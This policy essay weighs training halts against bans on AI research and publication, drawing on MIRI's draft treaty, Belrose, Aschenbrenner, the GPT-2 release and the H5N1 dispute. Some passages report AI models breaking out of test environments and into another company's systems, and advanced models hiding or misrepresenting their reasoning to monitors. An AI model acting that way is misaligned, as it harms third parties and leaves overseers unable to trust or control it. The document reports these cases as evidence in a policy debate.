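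Scher and colleagues assume that steady progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s now needs two years to perform 10^24 operations. After one year of such progress, it could reach the same capability in about eight months, and after three years, in 27 days. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, but not by much. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They mention 8 as a possible revision, but at their assumed rate, halving the limit would make up for less than eight months of progress.

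Repeatedly lowering the cluster limit would eventually restrict home computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs. If governments lowered the limit by a factor of three each year, it would fall to the capacity of a single PC in roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everybody's computers and think it would be wrong to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research, so restricting it would directly affect far fewer people than restricting home computers.

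This is also a good reply to Yudkowsky's falling ceiling, but it depends on the rate and on whether researchers could sustain that rate after a halt stopped the large runs they use to test ideas.

Another reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a sudden improvement might give them almost none. They think a method that gets much more out of inference or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), for example, would put the agreement at serious risk.

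The last reason is that an approach other than today's neural networks might succeed. Scher and colleagues point out that present systems need far more data to learn than a human does, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If one of them needed little computing power, the thresholds and the chip rule would not stop it, and the restriction on research would be the only part of the agreement that could help. But they acknowledge that such a project might need only a few people and ordinary hardware, which would make the restriction hardest to enforce in this case.

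I find these reasons persuasive as an argument that a fixed compute cap will not hold for decades.

 They are weaker evidence that a ban on research would hold for that long, since they show only that the halt needs one.

### The objection about authoritarian government

A government that can inspect code, interview scientists and forbid lines of inquiry could use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues list central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers as parts of their plan that a government could abuse.

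Proponents of restricting research reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. Preventing this would give societies time to develop institutions that can handle such power. Proponents add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts publication of nuclear research. They propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

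The reply works for readers who expect superintelligence soon and expect it to concentrate power. Someone who doubts either prediction has much less reason to accept the new powers. The proposed safeguards also fit poorly with other parts of the draft. The Technical Body could widen the definition of restricted research unless Washington or Beijing vetoed the change, so the powers are less narrow than they look. According to MIRI's summary, details of the Technical Body's tests on new models would be secret by default. The penalties could also be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

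### Making it illegal to publish

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put more weight on publication. In the book's online supplement, *Why a research ban?*, they say that a single 2017 paper set off the boom in language models by describing an algorithm that suited specialised commercial chips. They don't know whether AI needs one more such breakthrough or five before it can improve itself. If people could ever train powerful AI on consumer hardware, they argue, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would be more onerous and would fail sooner.

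They want to ban publishing clever new AI algorithms. They admit no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they estimate the ban would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding.

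Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 99.9 per cent is a guess, and they offer no evidence for it. Even if it is right, it would leave about 70 of the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Seventy people without money, large computers or colleagues would make much slower progress than the present industry. But they might still find one important idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that one might be enough. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a ban would delay progress than to the claim that it would make a halt secure.

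Yudkowsky's published position has changed since 2023. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* relied on a falling ceiling on training compute rather than on restricting research. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, and said he would drop it if it complicated matters. The 2025 draft by his colleagues restricts research more strictly but permits far more applications.

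### How soon a halt would need research limits

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a narrower version of the argument, focused on timing. Barnett asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He concludes that they would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain progress for more than a few months, but he leaves the exact scope of those restrictions open. Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so his paper refines that draft's argument and is not independent support for it.

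Whether "a few months" is right depends on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP, like DeepSeek-V3, would fit under the draft's cap after one year at the slowest rate and after a little more than three months at the fastest. His claim therefore follows fairly directly from the fast estimates. If the slow ones are right, governments could keep the halt effective for longer by lowering the cap, though not for decades.

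Barnett also classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can move chips into monitored buildings after the fact, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method. This is a reason to restrict research early, before anyone is sure that a restriction is necessary, and it is also why a mistaken restriction could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. It describes international cooperation on safety research as more promising, which might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

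All these proposals assume that humans do most of the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate the work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of bringing superintelligence much closer through inference alone. That judgement looks less secure now that an unreleased OpenAI model has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. A government can interview a mathematician about her work, but it would have to monitor inference to stop a model from looking for a more efficient training method. The MIRI draft was designed to leave inference largely alone.

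## The view that stopping training already restricts research

MIRI adds Article VIII to its treaty because it expects a cap on training to leave too much research free. Critics of a pause think the cap alone would restrict a great deal of research. Machine learning researchers often answer a question by training a model and testing it, so a rule against large training runs also forbids research into whatever appears only in large models. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether models deceive their users more often as they get larger. It would train models of several sizes and run the same tests on each. Under a cap, the laboratory could still publish its results, but it couldn't get any for new models above the cap.

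### When the training run is the experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the premise most plainly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It treats "AI training and evaluation" as its main source of evidence and gives four reasons why small models are not enough. Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change with scale. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers can probably prove it only by experimenting on them.

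Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial reason to believe this. One can also accept the premise and still want a halt. Anthropic conceded that safety research at the frontier could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and said that if alignment looked nearly impossible, the right course might involve safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

How much research a cap would stop depends on where governments set it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only 9.6 per cent of it on the runs that produced its released models. The shares were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The companies spent the rest on trial runs at various scales, on generating training data, and on models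 they never released.

This might suggest that a halt would spare most research, but many trial runs could also exceed the cap. Denain and Wu convert compute into money with a formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that developers use chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second, achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that speed in pre-training, and pay $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. An experiment at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. OpenAI could have paid for hundreds of these in 2024, although Denain and Wu do not estimate how many it ran. At Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a single experiment would have cost at least $1.2 billion, so his cap would have stopped almost no experiments. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against MIRI's cap than against Aguirre's.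 However, the spending figures cover all research, and probably only a small part of it concerned safety.

### Belrose's argument

Nora Belrose applied the argument to alignment research in the 2023 debate. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. She thought a pause would break this cycle by limiting alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

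Belrose also argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. The method made language models better behaved and far more useful. She concluded that a government cannot stop capabilities research and expect alignment research to flourish, whereas some people conclude from the same overlap that alignment work of this kind is really capabilities research.

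As historical evidence, Belrose cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this produced little of use and some misleading ideas that persisted for years. Her examples included MIRI's theoretical work and philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and plausible mistakes to become accepted because nobody could test them.

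Other participants disputed her account. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took. Others doubted that a model's good behaviour showed much about its alignment, because a model with different goals might behave well while people had power over it.

The history is also a poor guide to what a halt would do. Before 2020 researchers had no capable models, whereas a halt today would leave them with every model that companies have already trained. Belrose's argument works only if researchers have little left to learn from these models, which was easier to believe in 2023. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems during a test, which shows that researchers have more to learn from existing models.

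### The Brookings objections

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, accepts that companies and universities may slow down if they choose. It opposes a moratorium imposed by the US government, calling it "legally dubious, unenforceable, and easily circumvented". This argument does not depend on whether alignment researchers need new models.

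Brookings finds no federal or state body with clear authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, is supposed to prevent unfair methods of competition, but a moratorium would require companies to stop and restart together. Congress has broader but still limited powers, and Brookings expects an immediate court challenge, partly on free-speech grounds.

It expects the government to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, with no easy way even to list who should certify. Violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless somebody reported them. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials with few other uses, AI research uses data and computing power, which are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses.

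The comparison is fair for a small cluster but much weaker for a frontier training run, which needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Brookings also does not consider a system like MIRI's or Aguirre's, which would track the chips instead of relying on companies' own reports.

The Brookings point about circumvention is harder to answer. A limit on size needs a measure of size, someone to measure it, and wording without loopholes. Brookings asks whether a moratorium would also cover related technology that lets developers build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. Developers can use that technology to get around a moratorium that leaves it out, but a moratorium that covers it becomes a restriction on research, with all the difficulties of Article VIII.

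The two critiques are in some tension, since a moratorium that nobody can enforce would not stop a determined researcher. Belrose answers that the wrong people would evade it. She predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories based in countries without a pause, often working remotely from home. If she is right, a poorly enforced halt could reduce safety research more than capabilities research.

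### Findings from existing models

The critics are right that a halt would prevent some findings, since some studies need a new frontier model. Others need only existing models, or no model at all.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best recent example of what researchers can do with existing models. In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The study first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more modest and more accurate, because the agents worked only on failures that existing tests can measure.

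Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by trick wording. They set out to correct these in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate monitor read their code before it ran.

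The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum of 1 would close 75 per cent of the gap between its starting score and the maximum. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another gives a combined score of 30 per cent, rather than 50. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

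The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the human methods 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' method for deception did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

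The study supports Belrose in one respect. Opus 4.8 is far more capable than GPT-4, and a training halt from 2023 until now would have prevented its creation. Chen and colleagues did not run the main experiments with weaker agents, so nobody knows how much of the result an older model could have achieved. An agent that can search for better alignment methods could presumably also search for more efficient training methods, which fits her claim that the two kinds of research are hard to separate.

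However, a halt that began today would barely affect this work. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a 30-minute run at half that speed uses about 9 × 10^17 FLOP. At that rate, running all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would use about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventh of the amount at which MIRI's draft would require approval for a single run. The agents ran on a finished model, and a training halt does not forbid running one.

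### Findings that need a new frontier model

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what AI companies hope to do, which is to have one model align its stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a copy saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap in an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

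This experiment could not be run until someone had trained a new frontier model. Now that Opus 4.8 exists, Anthropic could repeat the experiment during a halt, but it could not try the method on a successor. The result is also limited evidence about much stronger successors, because Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of capability and Opus 4.8 only 158. Testing the method across a larger capability gap would probably require a more capable model than any that exists. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

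Some of this loss is intended. If the next model might be able to escape its developers' control, a study that requires building it carries the danger that the halt is meant to prevent.

### Findings that need no model

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if AI agents don't sabotage the research they automate, they could produce a convincing but false assurance that a new model is safe. Alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to check, so mistakes could pass both human and machine reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the argument as saying that training agents to satisfy reviewers would tend to leave the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes.

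A halt would not stop anyone from writing a theoretical paper like the one by Bowkis and colleagues, which has been useful to experimenters. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason for choosing failures that tests can measure. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Belrose's history, in which theory without new models produces nothing useful. But Bowkis and colleagues were writing when AI agents already did research, so they had a much better idea of what to theorise about than theorists did before 2020.

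### The reply that existing models are enough

Supporters of a halt can point to what it would still allow. Scher and colleagues would permit training runs below 10^22 FLOP and possibly make exceptions for safety evaluations. They also do not count methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as new ways of prompting it, as training.

The allowance is generous for research that adjusts finished models. At six operations per parameter per token, a researcher could train an existing model of 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion more tokens before needing approval. The allowance is much more restrictive for research that trains a model differently from the start. To test whether a new pre-training method makes models less deceptive, a researcher might train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. That run would take about four times the computation allowed without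 approval, and inspectors would have to refuse it unless the method was already on the approved list or the Technical Body had made an exception. Small runs could provide some evidence, but not about behaviour that appears only at larger scales.

Access is another problem, because a few companies own the strongest existing models and a halt on training would not oblige them to share early checkpoints or weights with outside researchers. Anthropic's staff, for example, could keep studying the company's existing models in ways that university researchers could not.

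The reply also leaves open how anyone would know when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success. If that success comes only from models below the cap or trained before the halt, people will still have to judge whether it applies to stronger ones. They concede that a more cautious industry might manage to automate alignment research, but call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and building more capable ones adds to the risk. These are good reasons not to rush, but they don't provide a test for restarting.

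Some participants in the 2023 debate preferred what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause". Companies would keep training models until just before AI became dangerous and then stop, so that researchers had the best possible models to study. But nobody knows when that point has arrived. Waiting since 2023 has given researchers much better models to study, but some of those models have already broken out of their test environments.

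## The view that information should be controlled while training continues

Critics of a pause want training to continue so that researchers can learn from stronger models. Some of these critics would let trusted developers continue training but withhold the methods and weights from everyone else, mainly because they fear that a hostile government or a terrorist group will obtain a powerful model. They think a halt would only give less careful developers time to catch up.

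### What an algorithmic secret is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that American companies must protect their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the breakthroughs needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

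Aschenbrenner thought the secrets needed protection sooner. A thief who took GPT-4's weights would gain little without the method for building its successor, but companies were already working out the methods for AGI. He expected the key ones to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That urgency depends on AGI arriving soon, which Kannegieter questioned in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024).

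Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about half an order of magnitude a year. If a company keeps all its improvements secret for t years, its advantage is

advantage = 10^(0.5 × t)

A company with a one-year lead in methods could match a rival that had about 3 times as much computing power. A two-year lead would make up for a factor of about 10, and a four-year lead for a factor of about 100. Aschenbrenner guessed that US limits on chip exports roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies, so one year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of those limits.

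The formula holds only if rivals discover nothing for themselves. If they independently found improvements worth half the exponent, secrecy would give the leading company a tenfold advantage after four years instead of a hundredfold one.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies can protect their secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know in detail how a breakthrough works. Trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. To keep secrets from a determined state, he would go much further and require security clearances, constant monitoring, limits on leaving the job and data centres cut off from outside networks. He accepts that this might slow research by 10 per cent. In his view, the United States would do better to advance at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and share them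 all with China.

He also argues that a lead of one or two years would give American developers some time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would force them to race. Secrecy could therefore provide some of the time that others hope to get from a halt. But a lead doesn't oblige a company to use that time for safety.

Aschenbrenner expected a few American companies to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets. An April 2026 Associated Press report, published by PBS as *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, described China as narrowing the gap. Leaks could explain this, but so could independent discovery or copying that requires no stolen secrets.

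### Current versions of the view

In that kind of copying, called distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that he committed the administration to sharing information with American companies and coordinating their defences. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill to identify the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

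Kratsios gave a safety reason as well as a commercial one, warning in passages quoted by ASIS International that distillation lets copiers deliberately remove a model's security protections. His memorandum is the clearest recent government statement that American companies should keep developing frontier models while the government stops others from acquiring those models' capabilities. However, it concerns copying, and restricting the publication of research would go further.

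Anthropic holds a more cautious version of this view. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models. But Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes him as adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wants training to continue, but not as fast as possible.

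### Withholding papers, code and weights

A developer can publish a paper without the code, or the code without the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why each choice affects different people. A release most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what the developer releases.

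| What the developer withholds | Who loses most | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Skilled laboratories that have not had the idea | Laboratories that discover it independently |
| Code | Less skilled groups | Engineers who can rebuild it from the paper |
| Weights | Groups that cannot afford the training | Groups with the method, data and chips to train a similar model |

Withholding code does little against a foreign government whose engineers are good enough to rewrite it from the paper. If the developer releases the model's weights, a terrorist group can simply run the model, so withholding the paper does little to stop it.

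A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A company can keep its papers, code and weights secret and still give away some of a model's abilities by selling access to it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a limit on each customer's use might not have stopped them.

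### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold information about a language model on 14 February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abusive text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the dataset, the training code or the weights of the full model, but it released a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with that smaller model.

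OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the smaller versions.

Many academics who worked on language disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Other researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

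Secrecy only briefly kept others from building an equivalent model. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show how easily a malicious group could do the same. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI had never expected to prevent replication. It wanted to limit who did it first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences, and the delay of nearly nine months in releasing the model achieved those modest aims.

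It is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not know about every threat. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of observed misuse might mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or only that few people had yet found GPT-2 useful enough to abuse.

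OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI that nobody could control research in the area without slowing AI as a whole. It therefore published the ideas but withheld what others would need to reproduce the model cheaply.

Companies later began to withhold ideas too, often for commercial reasons. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but had since stopped publishing their advances. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers at DeepMind's parent company had introduced the transformer, but one researcher could not imagine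 DeepMind releasing the transformer papers now.

Former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back findings that made Google's models look weak, as well as findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Keeping those findings private protects a company's reputation or its relations with a rival, rather than a method, and it deprives users of warnings.

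The restricted release of Mythos had a stronger security reason. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and it wanted its partners to find the vulnerabilities in their own systems before hackers did. But security was probably not the only motive. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, notes that Mythos was expensive to run and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its other products. Restricting access also made distillation harder. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected companies to keep their best models private for a mix of these reasons.

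In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pre-training and called for "common limits" across the industry. Altman said OpenAI was being transparent about its progress in the hope that the field could agree on such limits. An agreement would be much harder to reach if companies concealed how fast they were advancing.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

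Supporters of open publication often compare dangerous AI research to a flaw in software. Once researchers publish the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, usually within weeks, and send the fix to users. OpenAI borrowed a term from software security in 2019 when it called the staged release of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure".

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is often misleading. Whether publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and how much it costs to put in place. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only full remedy was to replace the locks, so landlords could do much less with the information than a software company could do with a report of a flaw in its software.

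Many uses of AI exploit social habits, which are even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change. Programs that detect AI-generated material help only partly, since attackers can train their models to evade them. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of text from the full GPT-2, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

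Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases. They also deliberately left out the wider benefits of science, so someone could accept their conclusion and still think those benefits justify publication.

Mythos is closer to the software case than GPT-2 was, because software companies can fix most of the vulnerabilities it finds. Giving defenders early access therefore makes sense. Early access makes less sense for a model that helps people imitate voices or write propaganda, because there may be nothing to fix before public release.

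Researchers sometimes defend publishing by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every group used it, nobody would hold anything back. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. This is a good reason to prefer a shared rule to separate decisions by each company, although someone would have to decide which findings the rule covers.

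Most of their analysis concerns deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they consider accidents, which come from defects in the technology itself that other researchers might correct after publication. A developer that fears its own model will escape control therefore has more reason to share information with outsiders than one that fears only theft.

### The race and outside scrutiny

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that publishing code and algorithms brings competing developers closer together. If making an advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer two years ahead can do that work and keep its lead. A developer whose rivals are only weeks behind would lose its lead by stopping to do the same work, perhaps to the least careful of them. In a close race, a developer also risks falling behind if it uses a safety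 measure that slows its system down.

The strongest reason to combine secrecy with continued training is that it might let the leading company pause later, when a pause would be most useful. But this argument depends on the leader being comfortably ahead. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes a field in which five, six or seven companies may soon share the top. In such a field, no company has much room to stop, and secrecy leaves each one unsure how far its rivals have got.

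Openness also means that developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, Bostrom notes, because everyone has the same algorithms. Supporters of a training halt might welcome this, since governments can control computing power more easily than ideas. Published methods would still weaken any limit on computing power, however.

Bostrom doubts that openness changes the speed of AI development by much. Openness spreads ideas quickly and saves researchers from repeating one another's work, but a company may invest more in research if it can keep the profits from its discoveries. A publication ban could therefore leave the pace of development unchanged, or even raise it, which makes it a poor substitute for a halt if speed is the problem.

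The first argument against secrecy is that it limits outside scrutiny. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get much clearer feedback on capability. Outside researchers can correct this bias, and they have less financial interest in concluding that a system is safe. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets the public see some of what happens inside laboratories, which people need to hold companies responsible.

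AI companies already disclose less to outsiders than they used to. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, with little disclosure about their training. Freedom Bunker repeats a November Axios report that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Independent researchers cannot check such a claim or look for a remedy without access to the models.

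Secrecy also does not prevent harm that a trusted developer causes by accident. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased model whose weights OpenAI had not shared.

Secrecy tends to favour companies that are already big. In a closed field, Bostrom argues, each developer has to make every necessary discovery itself, so a group twice as large may have more than twice the chance of winning. Big Technology suggests that the leaders could increase their advantage by reserving their best models for their own products, which competitors with older models could not match. Altman rejected the idea and called concentrated power over AI "terrifying". But a government that required secrecy for security reasons would give companies a respectable excuse to reserve their best models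 anyway.

Bostrom himself favors selective openness. He would have developers share their safety techniques, their goals and how they govern themselves, and let outsiders contribute to safety work. He is much more doubtful about sharing algorithms and code when advanced AI is close. This is more sensible than complete openness or complete secrecy, but it requires a company to separate safety research from the rest. That is hard because a technique that makes a model better behaved can also make it more capable, as Belrose's example of human feedback shows. Weights are easier to handle because a company can guard them and still publish much of its safety research.

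### The H5N1 influenza dispute

In 2011, biologists and governments faced a choice between restricting information and restricting research. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had studied how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Some scientists feared that the papers would help a terrorist, while others worried more about a laboratory accident.

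| Date | Decision | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | The US government announces its advisory board's recommendation to publish the conclusions without the full methods | Publication |
| 20 January 2012 | Leading influenza researchers announce a voluntary 60-day pause | Experiments |
| 30 March 2012 | The advisory board recommends publishing both revised papers | Publication |
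| 27 April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence | Publication |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* and then *Science* publish the papers in full | Publication |
| 23 January 2013 | Researchers end their pause | Experiments |
| 17 October 2014 | The US government pauses new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Experiments |
| 19 December 2017 | The US government lifts the funding pause | Experiments |

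The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could only advise. It wanted the authors to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, while public health officials and qualified scientists received them privately. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay.

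At the end of March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately help someone cause harm and that the findings might improve surveillance of the virus. The attempt to withhold the methods had lasted a little over three months.

The researchers had planned to pause the experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Anyone could read the full papers from June 2012, while the main laboratories were still not doing the experiments. When the researchers ended the pause, they said that scientists should wait if their governments, like that of the United States, had not yet settled the conditions for the work.

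The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, under European rules on sensitive goods and technology. Fouchier applied under protest and received it, but Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court agreed with the government that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

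In 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause did not forbid publication or apply to laboratories that used other money. When the government lifted it after three years, the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals to do such studies.

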